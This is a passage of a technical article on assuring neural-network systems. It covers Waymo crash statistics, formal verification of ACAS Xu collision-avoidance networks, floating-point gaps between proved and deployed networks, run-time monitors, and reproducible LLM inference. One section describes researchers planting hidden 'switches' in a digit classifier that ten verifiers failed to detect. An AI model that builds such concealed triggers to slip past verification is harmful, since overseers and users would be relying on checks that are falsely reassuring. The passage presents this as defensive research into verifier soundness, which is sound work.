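That is almost the 275 million miles in the formula, but the formula applies only if there were no deaths. Waymo counts fatal crashes together with those that cause serious injuries, so its published totals don't show whether anyone died. The company says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistical test on deaths alone. At the national rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over the same distance.

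Types of crash that happen more often can support firmer conclusions. Waymo gives the following crash rates per million miles, with the rates for human drivers adjusted for where its cars drive.

| Crashes | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| With any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

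The top row corresponds to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

These are the company's own figures, but an outside study reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It reports 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The result varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

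The study still depended on mileage that Waymo chose to publish. Other companies don't release theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. The researchers also had to judge from each report whether a person would have called the police. They decided that a person would have done so in 22 per cent of the 736 crashes they considered across all companies.

### When the count misleads

All of these calculations assume that the trials are independent and that neither the conditions nor the system changes. In practice, none of these assumptions holds exactly.

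ACAS Xu can issue an advisory every second, but a hundred advisories in one encounter aren't a hundred independent trials, because each situation closely resembles the one before. If a car drives the same street a thousand times, the later trips reveal less than the first few. A larger fleet collects miles faster, but every car running the same software has the same faults. If thousands of cars meet the same storm or unusual signal, they may all fail together.

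The record also applies only to the conditions in which the fleet collected it. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, and it can't adjust the human crash rates for time of day. The company says its cities get no appreciable snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that have been mapped beforehand. The results can still be right for those roads, but a tester can't assume the same crash rate on a snowy motorway. Simulations have a similar limit. If a collision-avoidance system got through 1.5 million simulated encounters without a near collision, the formula would put the near-collision rate below 2 in a million, but only for encounters like the simulated ones.

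Finally, the system changes with each software release. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases because smaller groups would give weaker statistics, and it uses a separate safety review to decide whether each new release is ready. The combined record shows how the service has performed overall, but the current release may have driven only a small part of those miles, and an update can introduce new faults. Suppose the 271.3 million miles were split equally among ten releases. Even if the latest one had driven its 27 million miles without a death, the formula could only show that its death rate was below about 11 per 100 million miles, which is ten times the human rate.

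## Proving behaviour instead of testing it

Testing can't establish the failure rates that the most critical functions need. Formal verification instead uses a mathematical proof to show that a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated range. A proof can still mislead if the property leaves out something important, or if the proof assumes something that isn't true of the machine in use. Researchers have run into both problems with neural networks.

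### Proofs about written programs

One of the best-known proofs about a hand-written program is for seL4, a kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what other programs can do. In 2009 seL4's developers finished proving that about 8,700 lines of C code never do anything that a formal specification doesn't allow, whatever requests other programs make. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, and a computer checked every step. The developers assumed that the hardware, the compiler, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct.

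CompCert is a C compiler that removes most of the need to assume that the compiler is correct. Its developers proved that the assembly code it produces behaves as the C program does, provided that the C program has a defined meaning. The proof relies on formal descriptions of C and of the processor's instructions, so a mistake in those descriptions could invalidate the guarantee.

People can write such proofs because programmers divide a program into functions with known purposes, and a proof can deal with one function at a time. A network has no such parts, so a program that verifies one has to work through all of its arithmetic.

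### From a property to a proof

A property of a network consists of an input range and a requirement on the output. For ACAS Xu, the range might be every encounter in which the intruder is close and directly ahead, and the requirement might be that the network never outputs "clear of conflict". The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in the range that breaks the requirement. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

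The simplest way to do this is to pass ranges through the layers instead of single numbers. Suppose a node computes 2a − b + 1, where a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 3. The result is at least 0 − 3 + 1 = −2 and at most 2 − 0 + 1 = 3, and the ReLU then raises the lower limit to 0. The verifier repeats this for every node until it has a range for each of the five scores. The lowest score wins in these networks, so if the lowest possible score for "clear of conflict" is above the highest possible score for a strong left turn, the network can't choose "clear of conflict" anywhere in the input range.

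Often the ranges come out too wide to prove anything. Take

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

for x between 0 and 1. Each ReLU gives a number between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two as unrelated, so it puts y between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1, although y is always 0. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call this the dependency problem and warn that it can greatly exaggerate the output range of a complex function. A better verifier keeps a formula for each node in terms of the inputs. Since x is never negative here, ReLU(x) is simply x, and y = x − x = 0.

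Now let x range from −1 to 1. No single straight line describes ReLU(x) any more, because it is 0 for negative x and equal to x otherwise. The verifier can instead bound it below by 0 and x, and above by (x + 1)/2, the line that joins the two ends of the curve. If two separate nodes compute the two ReLUs, the verifier has to allow for one being at its upper limit while the other is at its lower limit. These limits are furthest apart at x = 0, where they differ by 1/2, so the verifier's range for y is −1/2 to 1/2, which is narrower than −1 to 1 but still wider than the exact answer of 0.

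The verifier closes the gap by splitting the inputs into two cases. It first assumes that x is at most 0, so both ReLUs output 0 and y = 0. It then assumes that x is at least 0, so both ReLUs output x, and y is again 0. The two cases cover every input, so y is always 0 and the proof is complete.

Each split can double the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU nodes, so splitting on all of them could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, which is about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that you can check a counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but no known method always finds one, or rules one out, in a reasonable time. Useful verifiers therefore have to avoid most of the splits.

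### Reluplex on ACAS Xu

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues presented in 2017, extends the simplex method, a standard way to find numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and limits. It gives each hidden node two variables, one for its value before the ReLU and one for its value after, and temporarily allows them to violate the ReLU relationship.

The two-node network that returns its input unchanged shows how this works. Suppose the question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every value at 0 and raises the output to 0.5, which requires the first hidden node to give 0.5. That node's value before the ReLU is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5, which makes the network's input 0.5. All the values are now consistent, so the answer is yes, and Reluplex has found it without splitting a node. In the ACAS Xu tests,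 it split a node only after repairing it five times. Splitting a node also narrows the ranges of others, and after Reluplex had split about 10 per cent of the nodes, the narrower ranges often made it unnecessary to split the rest.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on most of the 45 networks and some on only one.

| Property | Requirement | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Proved for 41 networks, 4 ran out of time | 110 |
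| 2 | Similar encounters: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 |
| 3 and 4 | Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | Both proved for 42 | 11 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | Proved for 1 | 5 |
| 6, 9 and 10 | Consistent advisories in particular regions | Each proved for 1 | 83 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Ran out of time on 1 | – |
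| 8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | Violated by 1 | 11 |

Checking property 4 took about five minutes per network, while checking property 6 took 50 hours for a single network. The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real fault, because the network's advisory differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network.

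The violations of property 2 are harder to judge. In 35 networks, "clear of conflict" could be the worst-rated advisory even though the intruder was far away and slow. Katz and colleagues considered this acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. They may have been right, but they decided what the requirement should have been only after the verifier found the violations.

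### Adding the motion of the aircraft

Each of these properties concerns a single advisory. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) calls them "only sanity checks", because an encounter depends on a series of advisories. Each turn changes the geometry, which changes the next advisory. A proof that the aircraft stay apart therefore has to include their motion. Engineers call this closed-loop verification.

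Bak and Tran attempted such a proof in 2022 under the favourable assumptions that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory immediately, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. They worked backwards from near collisions, in which the two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have lost vertical separation. They first divided all these near collisions into 1,267,200 groups by position, heading, speeds, previous advisory and whether the vertical gap was changing.

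For each group, the program calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. It rounded those earlier states to a grid, ran the network on them, and discarded every state in which the network would not have given the advisory that led to the collision. Then it went back another second. If no states were left, the network could never steer the aircraft into that group. If the program reached a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, it had found a complete path from a safe start to a near collision.

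It usually found one in less than a minute. Rounding could have caused false alarms, so Bak and Tran replayed the encounters without it, and the near collisions still happened. In one, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as the intruder came within range but couldn't get out of the way in time. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back.

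Random simulation could have found some of these failures, but not the most surprising ones. Bak and Tran simulated encounters between aircraft at the same altitude in batches of 1.5 million, and each batch contained about 17 near collisions. In all 150 million of these encounters, the protected aircraft never flew faster than about 452 feet per second in a near collision, whereas the backward search found a case at 882 feet per second. When the vertical gap was closing, batches of the same size averaged 0.07 near collisions, so a tester running one batch would probably have seen none.

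These results don't show how often near collisions would happen in service. They also don't show that replacing the table with networks caused the near collisions, because Bak and Tran analysed the networks, not the table. The table might also fail in some of the same encounters.

Bak and Tran did prove, under the same assumptions, that the networks avoid every near collision in a narrower range of conditions, with the protected aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The program checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. It found a failure at 964 feet per second. The proof applies to a system that rounds the state before running the network, so an operator who wanted to rely on it would have to add the same rounding in flight. The network would then behave like a large table that calculates its entries on demand. The analysis also checked for near collisions only once per second.

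Julian and Kochenderfer had earlier proved closed-loop safety for two simplified systems of their own, one with turns and one with climbs and descents. In the system with turns, both aircraft flew at fixed speeds. Their method can allow for sensor errors and slow pilots, which Bak and Tran's assumptions exclude. But when they let the aircraft accelerate or turn more sharply, they eventually could not guarantee safety.

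### Checking the exact diagrams

The 2026 binary decision diagrams make it much easier to prove properties of single advisories. Boniol and colleagues build one diagram for the states where a property applies and another for the outcome it requires. They combine these with the ACAS Xu diagram to find the states where the property applies but the advisory violates it. If the combined diagram is empty, the property holds for the whole table. Otherwise, every path to "true" is a counterexample. The check requires no approximation or ReLU splits.

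Reluplex had shown that one network violated property 8. This property holds for the table used after a weak left turn, so the network probably did learn that behaviour wrongly. Reluplex ran out of time on property 7, which fails for two of the five tables, those used after a weak left or a weak right turn. A network that copied either of these tables perfectly would also violate the property.

Boniol and colleagues also added an eleventh property, that the system should output "clear of conflict" when the intruder approaches from behind and is no faster than the aircraft. This property holds for all five tables. They present being able to compare variables in this way as an advantage over network verifiers, which typically accept only a separate range for each input. However, Reluplex was designed to accept any linear relation between inputs, including this speed comparison.

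The proofs are exact only for the points on the grid. The eleventh property starts at a distance of 8,500 feet. In flight, the system might round an encounter at 8,510 feet to a grid point below 8,500, which the check didn't include. Like the original ten properties, the eleventh concerns one advisory, so proving it doesn't show that the aircraft will stay apart.

### What network verifiers can do in 2026

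Network verifiers have improved a great deal since Reluplex, and researchers compare them every year in the VNN-COMP competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 13 tools, compared with seven in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025). α,β-CROWN won both competitions. It combines linear bounds with case splits, as in the example above, and uses graphics processors to handle many cases at once.

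The ACAS Xu networks are still among the test problems. VGG-16, an image classifier at the other end of the size range, has about 138 million weights and biases, some 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Questions about such large networks usually concern small changes to one image, a far narrower range of inputs than "every intruder directly ahead". The time limits for all the questions about one set of problems can total at most six hours, so the 50-hour proof of 2017 would not have qualified. Despite the progress, Ladner and colleagues still describe network verification as an open problem.

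The scoring discourages guessing. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and no answer scores zero, so a tool that guessed would have to be right more than 15 times out of 16 to gain points. But the organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a violation, the second has to produce a valid counterexample. If every tool wrongly reported a proof, the organisers might never discover the error.

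In 2026 they also tightened the rules for counterexamples. Earlier competitions allowed for rounding errors by accepting counterexamples that missed the limits by a small tolerance. Suppose a property requires an output to stay below 5, and the output's true maximum is 4.99995. With a tolerance of 0.0001, an input that gave 4.99995 would have counted as a violation, and another tool's correct proof that the output never reaches 5 could have counted as right too.

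Now the input has to lie exactly within the stated range, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the property only within the tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers can't use the result to penalise a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge this is a compromise, because the organisers' run also involves rounding and other software might give a slightly different output.

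### The proved network and the deployed network

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with exact real numbers. The computer on board rounds after each operation, and its results can depend on the order in which it adds numbers up. Szász and colleagues demonstrated how large the difference can be with a sum that a single node can calculate:

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

The exact answer to 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 is 1. A computer that uses the common 32-bit floating-point format can't represent 16,777,217, so it rounds the sum back to 16,777,216 and gets 0. Later layers can use this result as a switch.

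Szász and colleagues built such switches into a network that reads handwritten digits. One version classified 98.11 per cent of the test images correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11 per cent with 32-bit numbers. Another switch responded to the order of additions. On one graphics processor set-up, accuracy rose from 0.11 to 98.11 per cent when the computer processed ten images at a time instead of one. They ran ten verifier configurations on the sabotaged networks. All ten missed both the switch that detected the number format and the hardest of three switches that detected the order of additions. None of the eight set-ups they tried triggered that last switch, but they argue that a verifier should still allow for it, because users rarely know every order their hardware might use.

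There is no reason for an ordinary network to contain such a switch. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined whether rounding also matters in ordinary networks. The certification method calculates a limit, L, on how fast the winning score's lead over another score can shrink as the input changes. If the lead is greater than L × ε, no change of size ε or less can overturn the result. With a lead of 3, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the lead can fall by at most 1.5, so the method certifies the input as robust.

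On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found certified inputs for which rounding changed the answer, but only for values of ε up to about two millionths. At the values people use in practice, a search found no false certificates. Murray then added a large constant to the nodes in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect afterwards. In exact arithmetic the two almost cancel, but the rounding errors grew about a millionfold. The altered digit classifier still got 98.33 per cent of the test images right, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certified images had a close neighbour that the deployed network classified differently.

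To correct for this, Murray calculates an upper limit on the rounding error and requires a larger lead. If the limit were 0.2 in the example above, the lead would have to exceed 1.7. The share of certified images fell only from 95.74 to 95.50 per cent for the ordinary digit classifier. For a classifier of small colour photographs, it fell from 46.12 to 18.90 per cent, although measuring the rounding errors before deployment raised this to 32.95 per cent. The method did not reduce the certified share when the calculations used 64-bit numbers, but it could not certify any images with 16-bit numbers.

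It is also limited to fairly simple network designs and assumes standard rounding rules. Murray proved the theory with a proof checker, but the Python program that issues the certificates has no such proof.

Rounding can also cause errors in a verifier's own calculations. Reluplex used rounded numbers for speed, and although Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error, they acknowledged that this didn't guarantee correct results. PyRAT, which came third in both competitions, guards against such errors. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN still assumes exact arithmetic in both the network and its own calculations. Szász and colleagues think the gap is easiest to close when the deployed computer always uses the same known number format and order of operations, because a verifier can then follow the same steps.

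### A monitor that can override the network

Developers can also leave the network unproved and rely on run-time assurance, in which a monitor switches control to a backup when it detects danger. They then have to verify only the monitor, the backup and the switch. This is much easier than verifying a network, but the monitor has to detect the danger while a safe action is still available.

In the encounter where the network turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path, a monitor could project the aircraft's path with and without the turn, and block the turn if it made a collision more likely. But it couldn't then tell the aircraft to fly straight on, because none of the five advisories means "do not turn", and "clear of conflict" leaves the aircraft free to manoeuvre. Bak and Tran, discussing another of their near collisions, suggest adding a "do not turn" advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer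 keep the existing advisories and adjust their costs during operation, and report that this can make an unsafe network provably safe in their simplified systems.

For ACAS Xu, researchers have proposed a "safety net" that stores the parts of the original table where the network is unreliable. When an encounter falls into one of those parts, the system uses the stored advisory instead of the network's. If the safety net covers every grid point where the network and the table disagree, the combined system matches the table at every grid point.

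This takes up much of the memory that the network was meant to save. Suppose a network agrees with the table at 97 per cent of the table's 90 million states. Storing the remaining 2.7 million or so exceptions at four bytes each would take nearly 11 megabytes, more than four times as much as all 45 networks. Boniol and colleagues give even higher figures.

| Way of storing one of the five tables | Megabytes |
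|---|---|
| Original table | 944 |
| Nine networks | 0.5 |
| Nine networks with a safety net | at least 65 |
| Binary decision diagram | 1.8 to 2.8 |

The 65 megabytes come from an earlier estimate that fixed one of the table's variables. Five such nets would need at least 325 megabytes, far more than the 120 megabytes Julian and colleagues aimed for. When the system only has to handle one intruder, the diagrams give the same advisories in much less space. With several intruders, a safety net that also stored the costs could still be useful.

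A safety net for ACAS Xu also depends on the table. A network that finds runways in camera images has no such table, so its monitor would need another reference, such as satellite navigation and a map, which can also fail. Enforcing the ACAS Xu table can block good decisions as well as bad ones. In Julian and colleagues' simulations, the network avoided a near collision by alerting early, and a monitor that held it to the table's advisories would have blocked that alert.

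## Running the same decision again and getting the same answer

An investigator who has the record of a decision will usually want to run it again and compare the outputs. If they match, the investigator can repeat the run as often as necessary and pause it to inspect the intermediate values. If they differ, the new run may not show how the machine reached its original decision. Hand-written programs and neural networks can both give different outputs when rerun, but engineers can prevent most of this, usually at some loss of speed.

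### Written programs that don't repeat themselves

The program that, below 900 feet, withholds instructions to climb or descend could give different answers on two runs with the same altimeter readings for several reasons. One is a race condition, described earlier, in which one task reads a value while another is updating it. The program might also ignore readings more than a second old, in which case a replay the next day would reject all of them. Or it might set "inhibit" only when the height reading is valid but check it every time. After an invalid reading, it would then use whatever value was left in that part of the memory, known as uninitialised memory.

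The output can also depend on something the program remembers, such as the previous advisory in ACAS Xu.

Programmers usually look for a fault by running the program repeatedly and looking more closely each time. *Execution replay and debugging*, a survey from 2000, explains that this doesn't work if every run takes a different path. Record-and-replay tools solve the problem by logging everything that could make the next run different.

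One such tool is rr, which Mozilla developed to debug the Firefox browser. In *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*, O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017) observe that processors are mostly deterministic, so rr only has to log the exceptions to this and whatever enters the program from outside. When the program requests data from the operating system, such as the contents of a file, rr logs the result. During replay, rr supplies the logged result instead of repeating the request. It does the same when the program reads the processor's time counter.

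To deal with races, rr runs only one thread of the program at a time and logs every switch between threads. During replay it has to switch at exactly the same point. It finds that point by counting conditional branches, where the program can take one of two paths, and checking that the processor's registers hold the same values as before. It doesn't rely on counting instructions because the processor can count an instruction twice if it has to restart it. Because rr also reproduces the program's memory, an uninitialised variable should hold the same leftover value in the replay.

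Recording with rr less than doubled the running time of programs that do little in parallel, but it slows highly parallel programs much more. *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) also criticises the size of the logs, although O'Callahan and colleagues say that storage isn't a problem in practice. rr can't reproduce faults that occur only when processor cores briefly see different values in the same memory. *OmniLink* (2026) reports the same limitation, but otherwise found that even tests with random timing replayed identically.

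A well-designed system may not need a record-and-replay tool such as rr. For a single known state, anyone with the right version of the ACAS Xu tables, the six measured values and the previous advisory can look up the advisory again. Also, rr can't help with a network that runs on a GPU (graphics processor), because it blocks direct access to the GPU.

### How the order of addition changes an answer

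As the sabotaged digit classifier showed, the order in which a computer adds numbers up can change a network's output. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, gives this example, where 10²⁰ is a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

The computer keeps only about 16 significant digits, so it loses the 0.1 in the first line, just as it lost the 1 in Szász and colleagues' sum. In another test, Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers that add up to zero, shuffled and summed them 10,000 times, and got 102 different results.

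Differences this small matter when two options have nearly equal scores. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and the score for a left turn is the sum of one 5 and seven 0.004s. If it adds them one at a time, each addition gives 5.004, which rounds back to 5.00, so the final score is 5.00. If it splits the eight numbers between two cores, one core adds the 5 and three of the 0.004s and gets 5.00, while the other adds the remaining four and gets 0.016. The total is 5.016, which rounds to 5.02. If a right turn scores 5.01 and the highest score wins, the computer picks the right turn when it adds the numbers one at a time and the left turn when it splits them.

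Most measurements of this effect come from large language models, the networks behind chatbots. They write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network gives every possible token a probability, the program picks one, and the network reads the whole text so far, including the new token, to give probabilities for the next. Even if the program always picks the most probable token, a rounding difference can change which token that is. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two answers to the same question that diverged at such a point. In one, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" had 43.91 per cent. In the other, "have" had 46.65 per cent and "know" had 46.64 per cent.

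After the first difference, the two runs are continuing different texts. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared answers that a model wrote one request at a time with its answers to the same requests on a busy server. The answers often matched for hundreds of tokens, but most pairs diverged almost immediately after the first difference. Two runs of the same aircraft encounter could diverge similarly, because each ACAS Xu advisory affects the next.

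### Why other people's requests matter

Thinking Machines Lab argues that these differences arise in a trained language model mostly because the group of requests processed together changes. The same group gives the same results every time. A common explanation is that the GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order and the sum depends on which finishes first. The lab argues that this is mostly wrong, because the model's calculations don't normally add numbers in order of arrival.

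A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. When the batch is large, each core can work out whole sums on its own. When it is small, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software splits each sum between several of them. In the example above, the left turn might score 5.00 on a busy server and 5.02 on a quiet one. A calculation is batch-invariant if a request's result doesn't depend on how many other requests the server processes with it, but the calculations in standard language-model software usually aren't batch-invariant.

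Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large model 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable token. The model produced 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". An investigator who reran one of these requests once, under similar conditions, would have had at most about an 8 per cent chance of getting the original text.

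The company then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch. For example, the standard software might divide a sum over 1,000 stored values into four parts of 250, or into more or fewer parts depending on how many cores were free. The new version always uses parts of 256, with the remaining 232 values in the last part. With these changes, all 1,000 answers were identical.

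The repair made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 after some improvements. The company had not put much effort into speed, so these times don't show how fast the repaired software could become.

A network on board an aircraft is easier to make repeatable, because it doesn't share its computer with other users and its designers can fix the order of addition. They still have to account for batch size, because a program that processed all the plausible states of an ACAS Xu encounter together could get slightly different scores depending on how many states there were.

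### Changing the hardware

An investigator may also have to replay a decision on a different computer. Yuan and colleagues ran the same questions on 12 set-ups, which differed in the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups, in percentage points, on 30 problems from a mathematics competition. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps two or three significant decimal digits, while FP32, a 32-bit format, keeps about seven.

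| Model | BF16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 |

A standard deviation of 9.15 points equals almost three of the 30 problems, and the gap between the best and worst set-ups must have been wider. The first two models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a rounding difference has more chances to change a token.

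Set-ups with equal accuracy can still produce different text. On another set of mathematics problems, more than 90 per cent of the first model's answers diverged between set-ups in BF16, and 2.2 per cent diverged in FP32. Using FP32 throughout also doubles the memory and time needed, so Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores most weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. LayerCast uses 34 per cent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 per cent of answers diverged.

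Using more digits makes flips rarer but can't rule them out. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found this in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* when they measured 2.6 million token choices. In about 1 per cent of them, the best token was at most about 10 per cent more likely than the runner-up, so a text of 1,000 tokens would contain around ten such near-ties. Closer ties were proportionally rarer, so if engineers make the rounding differences ten times smaller, they can expect about ten times fewer flips.

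A log of the probabilities can at least show which choices were at risk of changing between runs. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied much more from run to run than those near 0 or 1. They suggest that a single run may be enough to estimate how much an answer is likely to vary.

### ReproFuse and the date in the prompt

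Cooper and colleagues built ReproFuse to remove the differences rather than shrink them. It replaces the software for a network's linear layers, the multiplications and additions that make up most of the computation. Normally that software tries several ways of dividing up a calculation and keeps the fastest, which depends on the GPU. When the researchers ran the same search on three types of GPU, it selected the same method on all three for only three of nine calculations. ReproFuse selects a method based only on the size of the calculation. It also avoids the GPU's tensor cores, special circuits for multiplying matrices, because their rounding differs between generations.

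The linear layers gave identical bits on all three GPUs in every test. Cooper and colleagues then ran three language models on four sets of problems, making 12 combinations. With standard BF16 software, 31 to 100 per cent of the answers differed between at least two GPUs. With ReproFuse, no answers differed in 11 of the combinations, and one answer (0.08 per cent) differed in the other. The researchers traced that difference to a part of the network that ReproFuse doesn't cover, so its guarantee applies only to the linear layers.

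ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, another slow method. An operator who switched from standard software to ReproFuse would lose the speed of the tensor cores.

In the same experiments, a change of date made it look as if the hardware was causing one model's answers to differ. That model's software automatically inserts the current date into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. When a set of tests ran past midnight, some GPUs received a different date from others, and up to 37.6 per cent of the answers differed between GPUs when otherwise none would have. Cooper and colleagues fixed the date for all their reported tests.

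An investigator who reruns a decision from a log of only the user's question may not get the original answer, however careful the arithmetic, because part of the input is missing. The operator therefore has to save the settings and the complete input the model received, including anything that software added.

### Paying only for the answers that need it

Batch-invariant software slows down every request, including those nobody will replay. Gond and colleagues designed LLM-42 to avoid this. It generates a few tokens with the fast standard software, then checks them by running the model again on a group of fixed size, so that the order of addition is always the same. Suppose it has generated three tokens, and the check produces the same first token but a different second one. LLM-42 keeps the first, replaces the second with the token from the check, discards the third and continues. It also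 replaces the intermediate values the model stores for later use, since a small difference in those could change a later token. The user sees only tokens that have passed the check.

One test compared LLM-42 with the batch-invariant mode of SGLang, a program for running language models on servers. The test used 11 simultaneous requests, at most one of which needed a repeatable answer.

| Set-up | Tokens per second |
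|---|---|
| Standard software, no repeatable answers | 931 |
| SGLang's batch-invariant mode, one repeatable answer | 415 |
| LLM-42, one repeatable answer | 911 |

SGLang had to switch the whole batch to the slower software even when only one request needed a repeatable answer. When every request needed one, LLM-42 discarded and recalculated up to 11 per cent of the tokens in large offline runs, and it was 6 per cent slower than SGLang in one of eight tests. Its checks also briefly hold up all the other requests. According to Cooper and colleagues, LLM-42 works only within one type of GPU, so it doesn't replace ReproFuse.

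Estimates of how much repeatable answers slow a model down still vary widely. *CoRun* (2026) found one batch-invariant operation that took up to 36.2 times as long as the standard version. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, claims minimal overhead for a whole set of them. These estimates aren't comparable, because the first is the worst case for a single operation and the second is a developer's description of software it wrote for its own model. But they suggest that much of the slowdown depends on how much work engineers put in.

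Other designs avoid rewriting the calculations. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the batch at a fixed size by filling empty places with dummy data, which wastes computation when there are few requests. *Vosti* (2026) goes beyond testing and formally verifies that, under stated assumptions, the software gives each request the same answer. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes from results like these that bit-exact repetition is a "tractable engineering problem" and that no fundamental limit prevents it.

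Operators have to make that choice before anything goes wrong. If an investigator reruns an old request on batch-invariant software, the answer will be the same every time, but it may not be the one the original system gave. In the Feynman test, an investigator looking into one of the eight "New York City" answers might only ever see "Queens". An operator who wants to keep the standard software could in principle log the size and layout of every batch instead. Gond and colleagues observe that for most operations the order of addition depends only on the batch's size and layout, so identical hardware could repeat it.

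### Training the model again

Rerunning a trained model uses the same weights, but retraining produces new ones, and the new model may behave differently even if the data is the same. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Engineers can repeat both by giving the random number generator the same starting number, called the seed, but rounding can still make the runs diverge. Unlike the calculations in a finished language model, some of those that adjust the weights during training add numbers in order of arrival, so the rounding can vary between runs. Thinking Machines Lab mentions a common version of one such calculation that avoids this but needs 40 per cent more arithmetic. *DeepSeek-V4* describes software for making training repeatable, which the model's developers use to track down faults.

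Fu and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained the same image network several times with identical settings and got substantially different weights and outputs. More precise arithmetic reduced the differences but didn't eliminate them. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that updating the training software can also change the results, even when the random seed stays the same.

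Networks with different weights can behave identically. The two-node network described earlier would still return its input unchanged with weights of 2 and −2 going in and 0.5 and −0.5 coming out. But two networks can also agree on all their training examples and disagree elsewhere. In the earlier example with descents at 880 and 930 feet, one training run might put the change at 890 feet and another at 915, so the two networks would give opposite answers at 900.

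An investigator therefore can't recover a lost network by training it again. The new network might give a different answer in the case under investigation, and nobody could tell whether the old one would have done the same. The operator has to keep the original weights. Engineers can usually rebuild a hand-written program's logic from its source code, although they need the same compiler and settings to be sure of getting an identical program.

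### What an exact replay leaves open

If an ACAS Xu network advised a strong right turn and a replay reproduces all five scores to the last bit, the replay shows that the recorded network gives that advisory for the recorded input. It doesn't show why the weights produce a right turn, or whether the network would have advised the same turn if the intruder had been ten feet further away. Katz and colleagues found points where a small change in the input altered the advisory, and an exact replay at those points would not have revealed this.

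Joshi and colleagues go further and argue that making language models deterministic does harm. They report that models which seem perfectly reliable when tested once on a standard prompt often fail when the wording changes, and that rare dangerous answers show up only when testers collect many answers to each prompt. These findings are a good argument against judging a model by one answer per question, but not against being able to replay a past decision. A system can choose its tokens at random and still be repeatable if it stores the seed. Gond and colleagues use a method from SGLang that always makes the same random choice for the same input and seed.

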